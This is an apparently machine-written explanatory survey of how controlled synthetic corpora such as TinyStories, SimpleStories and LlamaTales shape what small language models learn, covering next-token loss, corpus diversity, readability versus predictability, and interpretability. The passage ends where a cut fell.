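# How controlled synthetic pretraining corpora shape what small language models learn

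## Pretraining, small models and controlled corpora

A language model is a computer program that takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It learns these probabilities from a corpus, a large body of training text. For most well-known models, the corpus consists mainly of web pages.

A controlled synthetic corpus is training text that a larger language model, the generator model, writes, rewrites or annotates to an experimenter's specification. The experimenter therefore knows what the text contains and can change one property at a time. Researchers train small language models from scratch on such text and compare the results to find out what in the text causes a model's fluency, its knowledge and the way it stores that knowledge. They also want to know whether they can teach a model values, in the sense of which acts it prefers, by choosing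 its training text.

### Predicting the next token

A token is a unit of text that a model reads or writes, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. The developer fixes the list of tokens, called the vocabulary, before training. For *TinyStories*, a set of short children's stories written by larger models, Eldan and Li (2023) kept only the 10,000 most common tokens of an existing vocabulary. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. The model uses them to compute, from the tokens so far, the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. "Small" here means roughly one million to seven billion parameters.

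During training the model sees real text and has to predict each token from the ones before it. One of Eldan and Li's examples begins "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for". If the corpus continues with "food", the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to "food". With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6, and certainty costs nothing. The loss is the average penalty over all N positions in the corpus:

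loss = −(1/N) × Σ log q(token | preceding tokens)

where q is the model's probability for the token that came next. The training algorithm, gradient descent, moves every parameter a little in whichever direction lowers the loss.

Suppose a certain situation appears 100 times in a corpus, and the character in it does act A 45 times and act B 55 times. If the model gives A a probability of q, each document that ends in A raises the model's score for A in proportion to 1 − q, and each document that ends in B lowers it in proportion to q. These changes cancel when 45(1 − q) = 55q, so q settles at 0.45. The average loss for the choice is then 0.69, compared with 1.31 for a model that gave A a probability of 0.9.

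Now the experimenter adds 100 documents in which the same situation ends in B. The balance becomes 45(1 − q) = 155q, and A's share falls to 22.5%, although all 45 original A documents are still in the corpus. Reducing A's share to 1% would take 4,400 added documents, and adding B documents alone can never reduce it to zero.

The result holds for any number of contexts and tokens. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) splits the loss into the entropy of the corpus, which no model can reduce, and the divergence between the model's probabilities and the corpus frequencies, which is zero only when the two match for every context. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) proves the same result for systems that predict a shopper's next click, showing that the best prediction after a given history is the histogram of what followed it in the data.

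### Why a model does more than count

That proof assumes a learner with a separate row of numbers for every context, which no real model has. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) reports that a model with k parameters and a vocabulary of ω tokens can exactly match the next-token frequencies of at most k/(ω − 1) contexts, if those frequencies can be anything. For ten million parameters and 10,000 tokens, that is about 1,000 contexts, far fewer than even a modest collection of stories contains. The same parameters therefore have to serve many contexts, and the model does well only by using what those contexts have in common.

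Because of this generalisation, the 100 added documents in the toy example will also shift the model's predictions in situations that merely resemble the one they describe. Finding out how far the shift will spread requires an experiment, because counting documents is not enough.

A model's capacity also affects what it learns. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings of bits, which contain no pattern, so the models could lower their loss only by memorising. GPT-type models held about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 4.5 megabytes for a model of ten million parameters. On ordinary text, the models memorised until they were full and then began to rely on reusable patterns.

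A small model can learn almost nothing from one source of data until that source's share of the training mix passes a threshold. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 30% of the mix, but about 80% of them when the share was 40%, whereas the toy calculation would have predicted a smooth rise. A 70-million-parameter model still recalled almost nothing at a 20% share, even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, because the model's limited capacity goes wherever it lowers the average loss most, and below some threshold the biographies lower it less than other uses of that capacity.

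Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model fitted well to an error-free corpus will still make errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear exactly once.

### Generating, filtering and rewriting

An experimenter can generate a corpus from scratch, as with TinyStories and TinyDialogues. For TinyDialogues, Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024, *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*) had GPT-4 write about 29 million words of conversation involving children aged 2, 5, 10 and 15. Generation gives the most control, but every frequency in the text then comes from the experimenter or the generator model. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) raises this problem for corpora built from artificial grammars,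 where researchers usually set the word distributions themselves and struggle to match those of natural language.

Filtering removes material from natural text. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, assembled corpora of 10 to 50 million words resembling what young children hear and read, then deleted the sentences that directly demonstrate certain grammatical rules. The remaining text keeps most features of natural language. It is a controlled corpus but, apart from any generated stories in the mix, not a synthetic one. The filter also limits what can be concluded. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024), on the English passive, notes that testing narrower hypotheses requires finer filters.

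Rewriting keeps the content and changes the form. Gu and colleagues, for example, rephrased biographies more compactly so that each fact would appear more often in the same amount of text. Annotation leaves the sentences unchanged and adds information to them, such as the speaker labels in transcripts of family talk. Feng and colleagues found that models predicted these transcripts less well without the labels. The effects of rewriting are hard to attribute because it changes several things at once. A compact paraphrase also has different words and a different sentence length, so an experimenter has to rule those out before attributing a result to compactness.

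### Controlled rearing

Controlled rearing means training otherwise identical models on corpora that differ in one respect. Feng and colleagues trace the method to cognitive science in the 1990s. The architecture, the number of parameters and the amount of text stay fixed, so any difference in behaviour must come from the difference in the corpus or from chance. Training starts from random parameters, so researchers repeat each run from several starting points, often only three.

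Researchers usually test grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in grammaticality. Yang and colleagues use pairs such as "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" (grammatical) and "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" (ungrammatical). The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, usually averaged per token. Random guessing would score 50%. Because the model doesn't have to answer questions, the test suits models too small to follow instructions.

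English allows unusual phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which "a" introduces a plural. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found 2,448 such phrases in a corpus of 100 million words, deleted them, added text to restore the corpus to its original length, and trained the same architecture on both versions. A model was counted as correct only if it preferred the correct form to each of four corrupted ones. Models trained on the full corpus were correct 70% of the time, and models trained without the construction were correct 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent. Ranking the five sentences at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time, which is still well below 47%. Programs that only count sequences of two or four words scored zero.

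When the researchers also deleted more common relatives of the construction, such as "a few days", the models rated the unseen phrases even lower. Deleting a larger random batch of text lowered the ratings less. Removing the phrases themselves therefore accounted for a drop of about 23 percentage points, and the models had learned much of the rest from related expressions. This is causal evidence, which a study of a finished model trained on an unknown corpus could not provide.

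A filter can miss cases. Misra and Mahowald's search pattern caught 17 of 18 phrases in a hand-checked sample, but when they simulated 300 missed phrases they saw almost no change, so leakage probably doesn't explain their result. A harder problem is that removing one thing changes the proportions of everything else. Yang and colleagues tested several rules, including when "want to" may shrink to "wanna". With 10 million words, accuracy on that rule was higher with filtering (78%) than without (65%). They suggest that the filter removed many ordinary questions, which made those with "wanna" more prominent.

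Passing the test also does not show that a model has learned the rule. On the same filtered corpus, a program that counts five-word sequences scored 77% on "wanna", level with the neural network. On two of the other three rules, the network scored only 56% and 53%, slightly above chance. If a network can learn a rule without direct examples, the text held enough information for that network, but this does not show that children learn the rule the same way.

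This design also works for conduct if it compares two acts instead of two sentences. Grammar determines which sentence is correct, but the experimenter has to choose which act counts as right, and then test whether the model's preference extends beyond the situations in the corpus.

### Stages of training, and the case for small models

Developers train AI assistants in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in ordinary text. Midtraining continues this with a different mix of data. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training then uses dialogues, human or automated preferences, and rewards to turn the base model into an assistant.

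*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, reports that the models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general knowledge. They were trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to handle long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training at 45 billion tokens. So for the smaller model, pretraining supplied about 97% of the tokens and post-training less than 1%.

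"Midtraining" has no agreed definition. The word reportedly comes from a mid-2024 OpenAI job description (*OctoThinker*, 2025). *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pretraining and posttraining. Here it means the last part of base-model training, including training on long documents.

Runs on that scale are too expensive to repeat just to test the effect of deleting one construction. Eldan and Li could typically train a model on their stories in less than a day on a single graphics processor, and Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. Small experiments also let researchers know exactly what text a model was trained on, which they seldom can with released models. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 releases and found that only three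 met the standard for disclosing how the pretraining text was divided among subject domains, and none met the standard for reporting overlap between training text and test material.

Results from small models may not hold for large ones. In the biography experiments, the share of the training mix at which learning rose sharply depended on model size, so a trial with a small model could make a source of text look useless even though a larger model would have learned it well. Gu and colleagues warn of this, and the warning applies to developers who use cheap trial runs to choose the data for expensive ones.

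## How synthetic story corpora are made and what small models learn from them

Before TinyStories, language models with around 125 million parameters could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English, even after long training. Eldan and Li saw two possible reasons: English might be too hard for a model of that size, or the training text might be too broad. A model trained on Wikipedia, for example, has to store facts from every field while it is still learning grammar. They tested the second idea by making a corpus with ordinary grammar and simple plots but little else. Others soon took a similar approach with synthetic textbooks.

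### The TinyStories recipe

Eldan and Li started with a list of about 1,500 basic words, meant to match the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old and sorted into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For each story, they randomly drew one word of each kind and a set of features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. They put these into a standard prompt, and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the story. In one prompt, they asked for the verb "decorate", the noun "thunder" and the adjective "ancient", along with dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about Lily, who decorates her room in an ancient house until thunder shakes the building and the roof falls on her decorations.

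The random words are there because generator models repeat themselves. Eldan and Li report that without them the stories stayed very repetitive even at a high temperature. Temperature, T, is a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less likely when a model writes:

new probability of a token = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where p is the model's original probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 nothing changes, and higher values flatten the distribution.

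Suppose the generator gives "toy" a probability of 90% and "storm" 10% at the point where it chooses a story's subject. Raising the sampling temperature T from 1 to 1.5 changes these to 81% and 19%, a modest gain in variety. But the higher temperature also applies to every other token. At an ordinary position, one token might be right, with a probability of 99.9%, while a thousand wrong tokens share the remaining 0.1% equally. At T = 1.5, the wrong tokens together get 9%. A story of 200 such tokens then contains about 18 wrong ones on average, compared with 0.2 before, so the text becomes incoherent long before the subjects become varied.

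Random words add variety without this drawback. If the 1,500 words divide evenly into three groups, there are 500 × 500 × 500 = 125 million possible trios. In a corpus of about two million stories, each word appears in about 4,000 prompts, even if the generator would rarely have chosen it. About 98% of the stories have a trio that no other story shares. Six features that can each be on or off multiply the number of possible prompts by 64.

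Newer generators have the same weakness. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, gave ten models 44 story prompts from an online writing forum. They then used an automatic method to decide which of two stories was closer to a third. If one of the two came from the same model as the third, the method chose it 80% to 90% of the time for most models. For pairs of human stories the figure was 30.8%. Raising the temperature and telling the models what to avoid made little difference.

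*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports similar repetition in answers to open-ended questions. At a temperature of 1, one model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8. But when they asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. They also found that changing the prompt increased diversity, and TinyStories changes the prompt for nearly every story.

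Eldan and Li also made TinyStories-Instruct, in which instructions precede each story. The instructions can include words to use, a sentence that must appear, a list of features and a short summary. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from the finished stories, so the instructions fit the text. In one variant, Eldan and Li never put a word list and a summary in the same entry. A 33-million-parameter model trained on this variant could still write a story that followed both, though they published only an example and no success rate.

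### What the small models could write

To grade the models, Eldan and Li wrote about 50 story openings by hand, many of which stopped mid-sentence. Each model completed every opening ten times. Eldan and Li told GPT-4 that a student had written the completion and asked it for a short assessment, then for marks out of ten. In the table below, width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and layers are the successive processing steps.

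| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 8 layers | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.68 |
| Width 128, 8 layers | 7.23 | 7.10 | 5.97 |
| Width 256, 8 layers | 7.72 | 8.02 | 6.54 |
| Width 512, 8 layers | 8.34 | 8.95 | 6.85 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 | 7.02 |
| Width 1,024, 1 layer | 7.77 | 7.47 | 6.36 |
| GPT-2 large (774M) | 6.43 | 6.04 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 8.21 |

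The model of width 64, with about a million parameters, writes with passable grammar but does not keep its stories consistent. Consistency rises sharply at width 128. Creativity improves more slowly, and even the best models score well below GPT-4. Differences of a few tenths of a point probably mean little, since some larger models in the full results score slightly below smaller ones.

Width and depth also seem to contribute to different abilities. The one-layer model got some factual prompts right but failed every prompt that required it to keep track of who had what or who was where. A narrow model with eight layers got no facts right but sometimes kept track of the situation.

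Eldan and Li compared completions from a 28-million-parameter model with those from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In one story opening, Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the small model's continuation, the soup is bitter, and Tom apologises and finds Jane some bread and cheese. In GPT-2 XL's continuation, Tom tells Jane that her soup "has to be fresh like your daughter". However, when asked which language people speak in France, GPT-2 XL correctly answered French, while the small model answered English.

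All of these openings are in the style of a children's story. The small models were trained only on that kind of text, whereas GPT-2 was trained on a broad mix. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a model with under ten million parameters can write coherent English if its training text is narrow enough, but not the broader claim that small models can match large ones. Researchers still dispute whether the easy words or the predictable phrasing made the coherent writing possible.

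Whether a model has "under ten million" parameters also depends on whether the count includes those that represent the vocabulary. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) point out in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* that the sizes in the names of the released TinyStories models exclude these parameters. With them included, TinyStories-33M has 68 million.

### What the grades miss

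GPT-4's scores are sometimes plainly wrong. In one story opening, a girl called Lucy is stuck on top of a wall because her ladder has fallen. The one-layer model wrote that Lucy climbed the ladder and rescued Lucy, and GPT-4 gave this 7 out of 10 for consistency. Another model wrote that Lucy climbed back down the fallen ladder, and GPT-4 gave this 4. Averaging scores over 500 completions reduces such errors only if they are random.

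The grader's errors may not be random, because it belongs to the same model family as the models that wrote the training stories. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of otherwise identical models on answers from different generators, then used the same generators as judges. GPT-4o and Gemini each tended to favour the model trained on its own answers. The effect almost vanished when GPT-4o was paired with LLaMA, and it was strongest for the smallest models. These experiments fine-tuned existing models, so they don't show how large the bias is for TinyStories. It would matter most when comparing TinyStories models with GPT-2, and much less when comparing two models trained on the same stories.

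Grading stories one at a time also cannot show whether a model is copying its training data. To check this, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories short and had the models finish them. The new endings shared few word pairs with the original endings, and most of their four- and five-word sequences appeared nowhere in the corpus. This rules out copying whole passages, but Eldan and Li acknowledge that the models could still be reusing plots with new details.

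### SimpleStories

The varied prompts used to generate TinyStories did not produce very varied text. Finke and colleagues found the phrase "once upon a time" in 59% of the stories and "a little girl named" in 17%. They also found duplicates, stray characters from encoding errors and some graphic violence. The stories had no labels, so researchers could not easily select only those about betrayal, for example.

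Their replacement, SimpleStories, has about two million stories in English and another two million in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Every prompt sets a theme (63 options, such as responsibility), a topic (48, such as secret societies), a style (23, such as lyric) and a narrative feature (26, such as inner monologue), which gives about 1.8 million combinations. Half the prompts also specify a grammatical feature, such as relative clauses, and a third specify a type of author, such as "someone curious" or "a cruel person".

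The prompt also controls the story's first word by specifying its part of speech and initial letter. This makes stories differ from the first token, so far fewer can begin with the same stock phrase. Finke and colleagues could then leave the temperature at 1 and exclude the least likely tokens.

SimpleStories is less repetitive than TinyStories, but it still relies on stock phrases and structures. Its most common four-word phrase, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5% of stories, and its characters often feel "a spark of" something or "the weight of" something. The hundred most common sequences of six parts of speech turn up in 89% of its stories, compared with 100% for TinyStories. The text is also slightly harder to read, with an average US school grade of 3.1 instead of 2.6. Finke and colleagues attribute the absence of violence to better-behaved commercial models, which means it resulted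 from the choice of generator rather than the prompt.

The labels record what the prompt requested, which may differ from what the story contains. When GPT-4o-mini was given 200 finished stories and the full list of labels, it correctly identified the topic 49% of the time, the theme 22.5%, the narrative feature 15.5% and the style 14.5%. These rates are well above chance, and Finke and colleagues treat them as lower bounds because they did not try to improve the judge's accuracy. But an experimenter who wants to know how much betrayal a corpus contains should read a sample of the stories as well as count the prompts.

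Finke and colleagues trained models of 1.25 to 35 million parameters on the new stories and report that these models beat TinyStories-33M on originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality, though TinyStories-33M nearly matched the best of them on grammar. The researchers call this better sample efficiency, which normally means learning more from the same amount of text, but they compare the quality of finished models of different sizes.

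Much of the gain came from the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The new models use a 4,096-token vocabulary built for these stories, including common prefixes and suffixes. With the same stories and architecture, it raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100 and quality by 27.5 compared with GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary. Finke and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so the experiment doesn't show how much better the stories themselves are. The judge is also a GPT model, closely related to the one that generated one of the corpora. The evidence that SimpleStories is more diverse is much stronger than the evidence that it trains better models, because diversity was measured by counting phrases, which doesn't require a judge.

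### Stories in Indian languages

*Multilingual TinyStories* (Halder and Mukherjee, 2026) applied the TinyStories recipe to 17 Indian languages. Each prompt combines a character, a setting, an object or problem, and a lesson, drawn from lists that allow about 3 million combinations (50 × 40 × 50 × 30). Sarvam-M, an Indian language model, wrote the stories in seven languages, and Google Translate translated Gujarati stories into the other ten. The corpus has 132,942 stories and 93.9 million tokens. Even Punjabi, the language with the most stories, has only 13,144, less than 1% of the number in TinyStories.

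Halder and Mukherjee measured how often word sequences repeat and how similar the stories are. Stories written directly in languages such as Malayalam and Tamil were the most varied, while translation tended to reduce variety. They mention preliminary experiments in which models trained on synthetic stories completed stories better than models trained on web text, but they give no scores or model sizes. It is still unknown whether a small model can learn to write coherent Tamil or Santali from this corpus.

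The text needs checking first. A filter deleted Latin letters from 41% of the Punjabi stories, and a published Punjabi sample is full of empty brackets, apparently where English words used to be. The 4,870 Manipuri stories contain 71,024 tokens, or about 15 each. That is implausibly few for stories of five to eight sentences, so the tokenizer may not handle the script.

### Are these models easier to interpret?

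Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a model do. Finke (2025) notes in *SimpleStories* that TinyStories models became a standard test case for this research, largely because they are small and still write real sentences. Eldan and Li made the stronger claim that such models are easier to understand than larger ones.

Their evidence was preliminary, as they acknowledged. They looked at neurons, the units inside a layer, and listed the words in 20 stories from TinyStories that activated each neuron most. In the million-parameter model, one neuron responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence and another to action verbs. Two neurons in GPT-2 XL had no apparent role. But the test was unfair to GPT-2 XL, which was trained on broad text, because a neuron that responds to legal language, for example, would look meaningless on 20 children's stories. GPT-2 XL is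 also about 1,500 times larger, so the comparison can't show that the corpus caused the difference.

A later measurement is less favourable. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on TinyStories and scored how well 100 neurons in each could be described. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the passages that activated it most strongly, then used only that description to sort 20 new passages by whether they activated the neuron. Average accuracy for ordinary models was between 56.5% and 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most of their neurons were hard to describe even though the text was simple.

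Korznikov and colleagues then changed the architecture so that only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could be active at once, and the score rose to 86.6% on the same stories. In this model, 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gave to the word "eat" when a hungry character went looking for something to eat. In *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025), Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues also made a three-million-parameter TinyStories model easier to interpret, by training it with temporary gates that let only a few units contribute at a time. Both changes improved interpretability without changing the corpus, so simple stories are at most part of the explanation.

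Finke and colleagues compared TinyStories and SimpleStories by training a one-layer model on each and listing the strongest links from one token to the next in its weights. In the TinyStories model, the strongest link ran from the start of the text to "once", and between 6% and 10% of the unusually strong links involved stray characters from encoding errors. In the SimpleStories model, the strongest links mostly joined pieces of a single word. This is good evidence that flaws in a corpus end up in the weights, where a researcher could mistake them for something important about language. It is weaker evidence that one model is easier to understand than the other. Finke and colleagues say that no measurement can yet replace researchers' judgement of how easy a model is to understand.

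Small models trained on broad text can be interpretable too. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple parts. The model had been trained on the Pile, a large and varied text collection. Many parts had recognisable functions, and combinations of them explained how the model chose "his" or "her" and closed brackets. The researchers could also change its predictions about emotions by editing the weights by hand. These results can't be compared directly with the neuron scores because the methods differ too much. A fair comparison would require training the same architecture on stories and on broad text, then scoring both models the same way on passages from their own corpora.

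Methods developed on story models may well carry over to larger ones, but the story models themselves are suitable for studying only some abilities. Korznikov and colleagues found neurons for sentence patterns, characters' states and story conventions. They say that models of this size trained on TinyStories cannot represent abstract reasoning, world knowledge or long-range connections.

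## Simple to read versus simple to predict

TinyStories uses common words and short sentences, so it is easy to read. It is also repetitive, so the next token is easy to predict. Researchers often credit the simplicity of the stories for the success of small models without saying whether they mean readability or predictability. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), for example, attributes the value of the corpus to its "linguistic simplicity". Eldan and Li tested an explanation based on the breadth of ordinary corpora. Their explanation is closer to predictability, because a corpus that covers fewer topics has fewer plausible next tokens.

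### Measuring the two kinds of simplicity

Readability is how easily a human reader understands a text. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates it as a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Statistical simplicity is how repetitive and predictable the sequences of tokens are. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. A common measure, which Finke and colleagues used to compare SimpleStories with TinyStories, is n-gram diversity:

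n-gram diversity = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

Here are two invented texts of 16 words each:

- "The cat sat. A dog ran home. Mum ate red jam. Sam hid one big sock."
- "The melancholy magistrate deliberated. The melancholy magistrate equivocated. The melancholy magistrate deliberated. The melancholy magistrate capitulated."

Both texts average four words per sentence. The cat text uses only one-syllable words, which gives it a grade of −2.2, below the bottom of the scale. The magistrate text averages 3.25 syllables per word, and its grade is 24.3, above any school grade.

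N-gram diversity ranks the two texts the other way round. If we ignore punctuation and capitals, each text has 15 pairs of neighbouring words. In the cat text all of them are different, so its 2-gram diversity is 1. The magistrate text has only 7 different pairs, so its diversity is 7/15, or 0.47. "The melancholy" and "melancholy magistrate" each occur four times, and two other pairs each occur twice. A five-year-old could read the cat text but would struggle to guess its next word, whereas in the magistrate text "melancholy" always follows "the".

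The proportion of distinct words or word sequences falls as a sample grows, because common ones recur. *TF1-EN-3M* (2025) describes three million machine-written fables that share a template. In an average fable of 325 words, distinct words make up 45% of the word count. Across 10,000 fables, they make up 0.35%. Comparisons therefore need samples of equal length.

If small models learn well from simple text because it is readable, a model trained on equally repetitive but difficult prose should write less coherently or need more training. If they learn well because the text is predictable, difficult words should do little harm, and varied text should be hard to learn from at any reading level.

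### The LlamaTales experiment

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Readability ≠ Learnability*, tested these predictions with two story corpora of about a billion tokens each, written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For LlamaTales-Jr, they followed the TinyStories recipe of random words and story features, and asked for words a five-year-old would understand. For LlamaTales-GRE, they kept the prompt structure and feature list, but drew the random words from vocabulary at the level of the GRE, a US graduate school entrance exam, and asked for writing suited to a college graduate.

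They compared the two with TinyStories and FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. The n-gram counts below come from about a billion tokens of each corpus (0.92 billion for TinyStories).

| | TinyStories | LlamaTales-Jr | LlamaTales-GRE | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 10.7 |
| Different 2-grams (millions) | 2.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 42.6 |
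| Different 4-grams (millions) | 88 | 110 | 161 | 574 |
| Perplexity under other models | 3.9 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 9.3 |
| Judged coherence (1 to 100) | 90.1 | 89.5 | 94.4 | 77.4 |

The two LlamaTales corpora are about seven grade levels apart. Based on the formula and the syllable counts, sentences average roughly 9 words in LlamaTales-Jr and 21 in LlamaTales-GRE, so the corpora differ in syntax as well as vocabulary.

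Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick then trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Each model was trained on 10 billion tokens, or about ten passes through its corpus. It then continued 1,000 stories held out from training, given the first 50 tokens of each, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored the continuations for coherence.

Small models do not need child-level text to learn to write coherently. A 33-million-parameter model trained on LlamaTales-GRE scored about as well on openings from that corpus as Llama-3.1-70B, which is about 2,000 times larger. Models trained on LlamaTales-Jr did about equally well on their own kind of story. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick saw the same pattern with machine-written sports reports, news and history articles.

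Models also progressed faster early on when trained on the harder text. Those trained on LlamaTales-GRE scored above 85 for coherence after one pass, while those trained on TinyStories or LlamaTales-Jr started lower and caught up over later passes. This is weaker evidence, because the LlamaTales-GRE stories were themselves more coherent (94.4 against 89.5), so a model that imitated them equally well would score higher.

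On a separate set of passages, the judge's coherence scores had almost no correlation (0.03) with human ratings of readability, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply prefer sophisticated prose. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had no human ratings of coherence to check the judge against, and relied on its agreement with a rough ranking of well-known models. The judge also belongs to the same model family as the generator, so its scores may favour the LlamaTales corpora over web text.

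To allow for differences in the training text, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick define a learnability ratio:

learnability ratio = coherence of the model's output / coherence of its training text

For LlamaTales-GRE after one pass, the ratio of the model's score to the average score of its training text is at least 85/94.4, or 0.90. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu would need a score of only about 70 for the same ratio, because the web pages average 77.4. Models trained on web text still had clearly lower ratios than models trained on synthetic text, whose ratios came close to 1.

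### Failure outside the training corpus

The high scores hold only for openings from the corpus a model was trained on. In one TinyStories opening, Lily, who loves rice, is in the park with her friend Tom when they see a box with a sign promising a prize inside. The 33-million-parameter model trained on LlamaTales-Jr wrote that they found a chocolate bar and shared it. The same-sized model trained on LlamaTales-GRE wrote that Lily was "skipping plans for her Instagram blog" and, a little later, that she was "out as a bird". Llama-3.1-70B, whose scores that model had matched on LlamaTales-GRE openings, continued the story sensibly. In its version, the box is empty, and a rice company later phones to offer Lily a bag of rice.

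Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found this loss of coherence across their corpora. The main exception was between TinyStories and LlamaTales-Jr, which have nearly the same recipe and the same intended readers. Many of the three- to five-token sequences the models wrote appear nowhere in their training text, so the models had learned to recombine the patterns of one corpus, not just copy it. Training on a mixture of the corpora might have made the models more robust, but Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick did not try this.

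### What the correlation with n-gram diversity establishes

Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick plotted each corpus's learnability ratio against its number of distinct 3-grams. The synthetic corpora had few 3-grams and ratios near 1, while the web collections had many more 3-grams and lower ratios. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick conclude that statistical simplicity predicts learnability better than readability does. Comparing LlamaTales-GRE with FineWeb-Edu supports the point about readability, because the two have similar reading grades but very different ratios.

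The case for n-gram diversity is much weaker. The plot has two clusters, which differ in many ways besides n-gram diversity. The six synthetic corpora score between 89.5 and 94.5 for coherence, and the three web collections between 60 and 78. Every synthetic document follows a set format, and an instruction-trained model wrote nearly all of them. The web collections also cover far more subjects, which was Eldan and Li's explanation. Any property that separates machine-written stories and articles from web pages would correlate with learnability about as well as n-gram diversity does.

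Among the story corpora, lower n-gram diversity did not predict better coherence. LlamaTales-GRE has 2.7 times as many distinct 2-grams as TinyStories, yet models trained on it became coherent sooner. SimpleStories is also more varied than TinyStories and produced more coherent models, although much of that gain came from the tokenizer.

A defender of the measure could reply that diversity does harm only above some level, and that all these differences are small beside the 42.6 million 2-grams of FineWeb-Edu. This may be right, but testing it would require corpora whose 2-gram counts fall between those compared here and FineWeb-Edu's. One generator could write them from prompts that range from repetitive to highly varied, with genre and coherence held constant.

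A theory of why predictable text is easier to learn gives better support to statistical simplicity. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measurements of a corpus. The first is how uncertain the next token is given the previous n tokens, which falls towards a floor roughly as n^(−γ). The second is the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart, which fades as n^(−β).

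A corpus of P tokens gives only a noisy estimate of these correlations, with an error of about 1/√P. A model can therefore make use of earlier tokens only up to the distance at which the correlation sinks into the noise:

n^(−β) = P^(−1/2), so n = P^(1/(2β))

More text lets the model look further back. If it quickly learns to use everything within that distance, its remaining loss above the floor falls as:

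P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the exponent is 0.185. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, so the exponent is 0.141. Halving the reducible loss would therefore take about 42 times as much text for TinyStories and about 136 times as much for WikiText, though the second figure is very rough because its exponent has an error of 0.025. The exponents agreed well with the learning curves of models trained from scratch on each corpus, even though Cagnetta and colleagues did not fit them to those curves.

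Most of the difference comes from γ, which means that uncertainty about the next word falls faster in TinyStories as context grows. Counting distinct n-grams does not measure this directly. The theory covers loss but not judged coherence. The two corpora also differ in author, genre and reading level, so the measurements don't show which of these makes the stories predictable.

### Are small models imitating an easy generator?

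Small models may also do well on synthetic stories because another language model wrote them. A generator mostly produces tokens to which it assigns high probability, and these may be easy for a second network of the same general kind to reproduce. If so, the source of the text would matter more than its reading level or its stock of phrases.

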